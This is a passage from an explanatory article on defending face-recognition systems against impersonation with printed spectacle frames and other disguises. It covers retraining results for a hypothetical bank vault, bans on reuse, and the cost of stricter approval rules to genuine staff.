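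The first test of the method used traffic signs. One model received 50 rounds of ordinary adversarial training, then 50 of the new training, and was compared with the 100 ordinary models described earlier for the same architecture and budget. Robustness and average accuracy rose as soon as the new training began. Accuracy on the signs that attackers wanted to imitate stayed about the same at first and later improved.

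Part of the gain in average accuracy probably comes from training on unaltered images again, since adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy. Untargeted robustness may well have fallen, because the new method attacks only some classes during training and allows many of the resulting errors. Such a drop is acceptable if the list of harmful errors is complete.

### What retraining did for the vault

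For the vault, Lin and colleagues used the four random groups described earlier, each with five burglars who had to pass as three of five employees. For each group, they took the model already trained against patches on the face and trained it with the new method for one epoch (one pass through the training data). For a fair comparison, they also trained the original model for one more epoch with the old method. The table shows how often the burglars failed when they attacked with printed spectacle frames.

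| | Original model | One more epoch of the old training | One epoch of the new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, reuse allowed | 25% | 31% | 89% |
| Group 2, reuse allowed | 27% | 38% | 65% |
| Group 3, reuse allowed | 84% | 55% | 97% |
| Group 4, reuse allowed | 73% | 68% | 84% |
| Group 1, reuse forbidden | 38% | 37% | 99% |
| Group 2, reuse forbidden | 72% | 73% | 91% |
| Group 3, reuse forbidden | 91% | 88% | 99% |
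| Group 4, reuse forbidden | 95% | 98% | 100% |

The new training gave the best result in every row. Lin and colleagues report an improvement of up to 3.52 times, based on comparing the new model for group 1 with the original. Compared with the model trained for just as long, the improvement is about 2.9 times.

The size of the gain is uncertain because there was only one training run per group. In group 3, one more epoch of the old training lowered robustness from 84 to 55 percent, so a single epoch can change the result a lot in either direction. Better evidence is that the new model was the most robust in all four groups, which would happen only about 1 percent of the time if the three models were equally likely to be best.

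Accuracy on all 60 people stayed at 98 or 99 percent. In groups 2 and 3, accuracy on the employees was at least as high as that of both the original model and the model given more of the old training. In group 4 it was 97 percent, compared with 95 for the original model and 100 for the one with more of the old training. In group 1 it was 92 percent, compared with 95 and 97 respectively.

Lin and colleagues play down group 1's drop in accuracy from 97 to 92 percent because it amounts to two of only 38 test photographs of those employees. But a sample that small can't rule out a large drop either. Three errors in 38 are compatible with a true error rate from about 2 to 21 percent. If the true rate is 8 percent and errors are independent, about 22 percent of genuine attempts by three employees would include at least one error, compared with 8 percent at the rate of one error in 38.

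### What a ban on reuse did

In the same table, when the bank kept the original model but forbade anyone to pose as two employees, robustness rose from 27 to 72 percent in group 2 but only from 25 to 38 percent in group 1. Averaged over the four groups, robustness was 52 percent with neither measure, 74 percent with the ban alone, 84 percent with retraining alone and 97 percent with both. The ban alone did better than retraining alone in groups 2 and 4, and worse in groups 1 and 3.

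A ban on reuse stops only those attacks in which the burglars can reach three employees but don't have a different burglar for each. In group 2, the burglars succeeded on 73 percent of draws with reuse and 28 percent without, so about three fifths of their successes depended on someone posing more than once. In group 1, the share was about a sixth. This is probably because group 2 relied on one or two strong impersonators, while group 1 had at least three burglars who could each pass as a different employee. Lin and colleagues did find that success rates differ greatly between attacker-target pairs.

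Unlike retraining, the ban also can't make a given model easier to attack, because every combination of impersonations that works without reuse also works when reuse is allowed. The bank doesn't need to know who the burglars are, but it needs a reliable way to enforce the ban, such as a camera that must recognise all three people at the same moment.

Recognising people in groups is somewhat slower and less accurate than recognising them one at a time. In a US government test, the best combination of camera and software identified 97 percent of people in groups of two or four, in under two seconds each, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS announces results of 2022 Biometric Technology Rally*. At that rate, the system would miss at least one person in 3 to 9 percent of groups of three, depending on how often the errors fall in the same group. Most errors came from the camera, so a bank may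 gain more from better cameras and lighting than from a better recognition model.

### When the burglars, the staff or the attack change

Lin and colleagues trained a separate model for each group, using other photographs of the same five burglars who later attacked it. A bank rarely has photographs of future burglars, so it could train on volunteers, but the experiment doesn't show whether that would protect against strangers. A developer could find out with the same face collection by protecting five people, training against 40 of the others and testing with the remaining 15.

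The method also does not account for dishonest employees, because it never attacks photographs of the people it protects. Yet dishonest employees are a main reason for requiring several approvals. To cover them, the developer could also attack each employee's photographs, treating all the other employees as the forbidden classes.

The retraining can also become outdated when staff change, because it lets the model misclassify attacked photographs of burglars as any unprotected class. If the bank later promotes someone from such a class to a post that can open the vault, the retrained model might protect that person less well than the original did. The bank should therefore repeat the training and all three checks whenever the list of protected people changes.

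*FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes closed-set systems, whose training includes everyone they will have to recognise, from open-set systems, which compare the features of two images and can handle new people. Lin and colleagues used a closed-set model, so enrolling a new employee requires a new output class and more training. An open-set system needs only a stored image of the employee, but the new loss doesn't apply to it directly because the loss uses the logits of fixed classes. A developer might instead penalise the model during training when an attacked photograph's similarity to any employee's stored image exceeds the match threshold.

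An attacker may also switch disguises, and resistance to one may not carry over to another. Tong and colleagues retrained five closed-set systems with the patch-based method that Lin and colleagues used as their starting point. Simulated cloth masks with a coloured grid still caused errors more than 70 percent of the time on four of the five. One system resisted spectacle frames and stickers but not masks. On another, retraining cut the success of masks from 100 to 24 percent but was much less effective against frames and stickers. These tests counted any error, so they don't measure how often impersonation succeeds.

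Detectors of computer-generated faces show a similar weakness. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), five detectors trained against PGD let through at most 0.3 percent of PGD attacks, but 7 to 43 percent of attacks using the simpler, single-step FGSM. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense strategies*, conclude that adversarially trained systems remain vulnerable to other kinds of attack. The bank should therefore test a retrained model with masks, stickers and make-up as well as spectacle frames before relying on the figures in the table.

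### What stricter rules cost genuine staff

Every extra approval is another chance for the system to reject a genuine employee. If it rejects each of three employees 2 percent of the time, independently, the chance that at least one is rejected is

$$1-0.98^3\approx 5.9\%.$$

The share of genuine teams of three turned away would be 2 percent if the same conditions always caused all three rejections, and it can't exceed 6 percent. NIST recommends a false non-match rate below 5 percent for each comparison. A system at that limit would turn away about 14 percent of genuine teams of three if the errors were independent.

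Whether requiring more approvals is worth this drawback depends on how often the burglars' successes occur together. The next table uses the earlier example of five burglars and five employees, where each burglar-employee pair succeeds 20 percent of the time and reuse is allowed.

| Approvals required | Genuine team rejected | Burglars succeed, if pairs are independent | Burglars succeed, if only the burglar matters |
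|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.9% | 80% | 67% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 47% | 67% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 14% | 67% |

If one burglar can pass as everybody, requiring extra approvals inconveniences the staff without hindering the burglars. Banning reuse would help far more, because it cuts the burglars' chance of success to about 6 percent even with three approvals, as calculated earlier.

More approvals can also delay an urgent response. *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, from myctrl.tools, advises organisations to consider this risk where public or environmental safety depends on acting immediately. It also suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder. Rotation means a retrained model has to protect more people, unless the bank trains it for everyone on the rota from the start.

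Stricter attempt limits also have drawbacks. Allowing each employee a second try would cut the rejection of genuine teams from 5.9 percent to about 0.1 percent if tries are independent, but it would also give burglars a second try with each disguise. A second try in the same bad light may fail too, so the bank should measure how often retries succeed before deciding how many to allow. Strict limits also let an outsider lock staff out by failing on purpose, a risk NIST mentions in its guidance.

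Requiring a second factor, such as a card, limits the burglars to impersonating people whose cards they have stolen. In the example with independent pairs, burglars with exactly three stolen cards would succeed with probability $0.672^3$, or about 30 percent, instead of 80 percent. The requirement also keeps out staff who forget their cards. If each employee forgets a card 1 percent of the time, independently of face-recognition errors, the share of genuine teams that fail rises from 5.9 to 8.7 percent.

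NIST also requires systems to offer users a non-biometric alternative. If the bank accepts a card and a PIN instead of a face, a burglar who steals both needs no misclassification for that approval. The evaluator should count this as another way into the vault.
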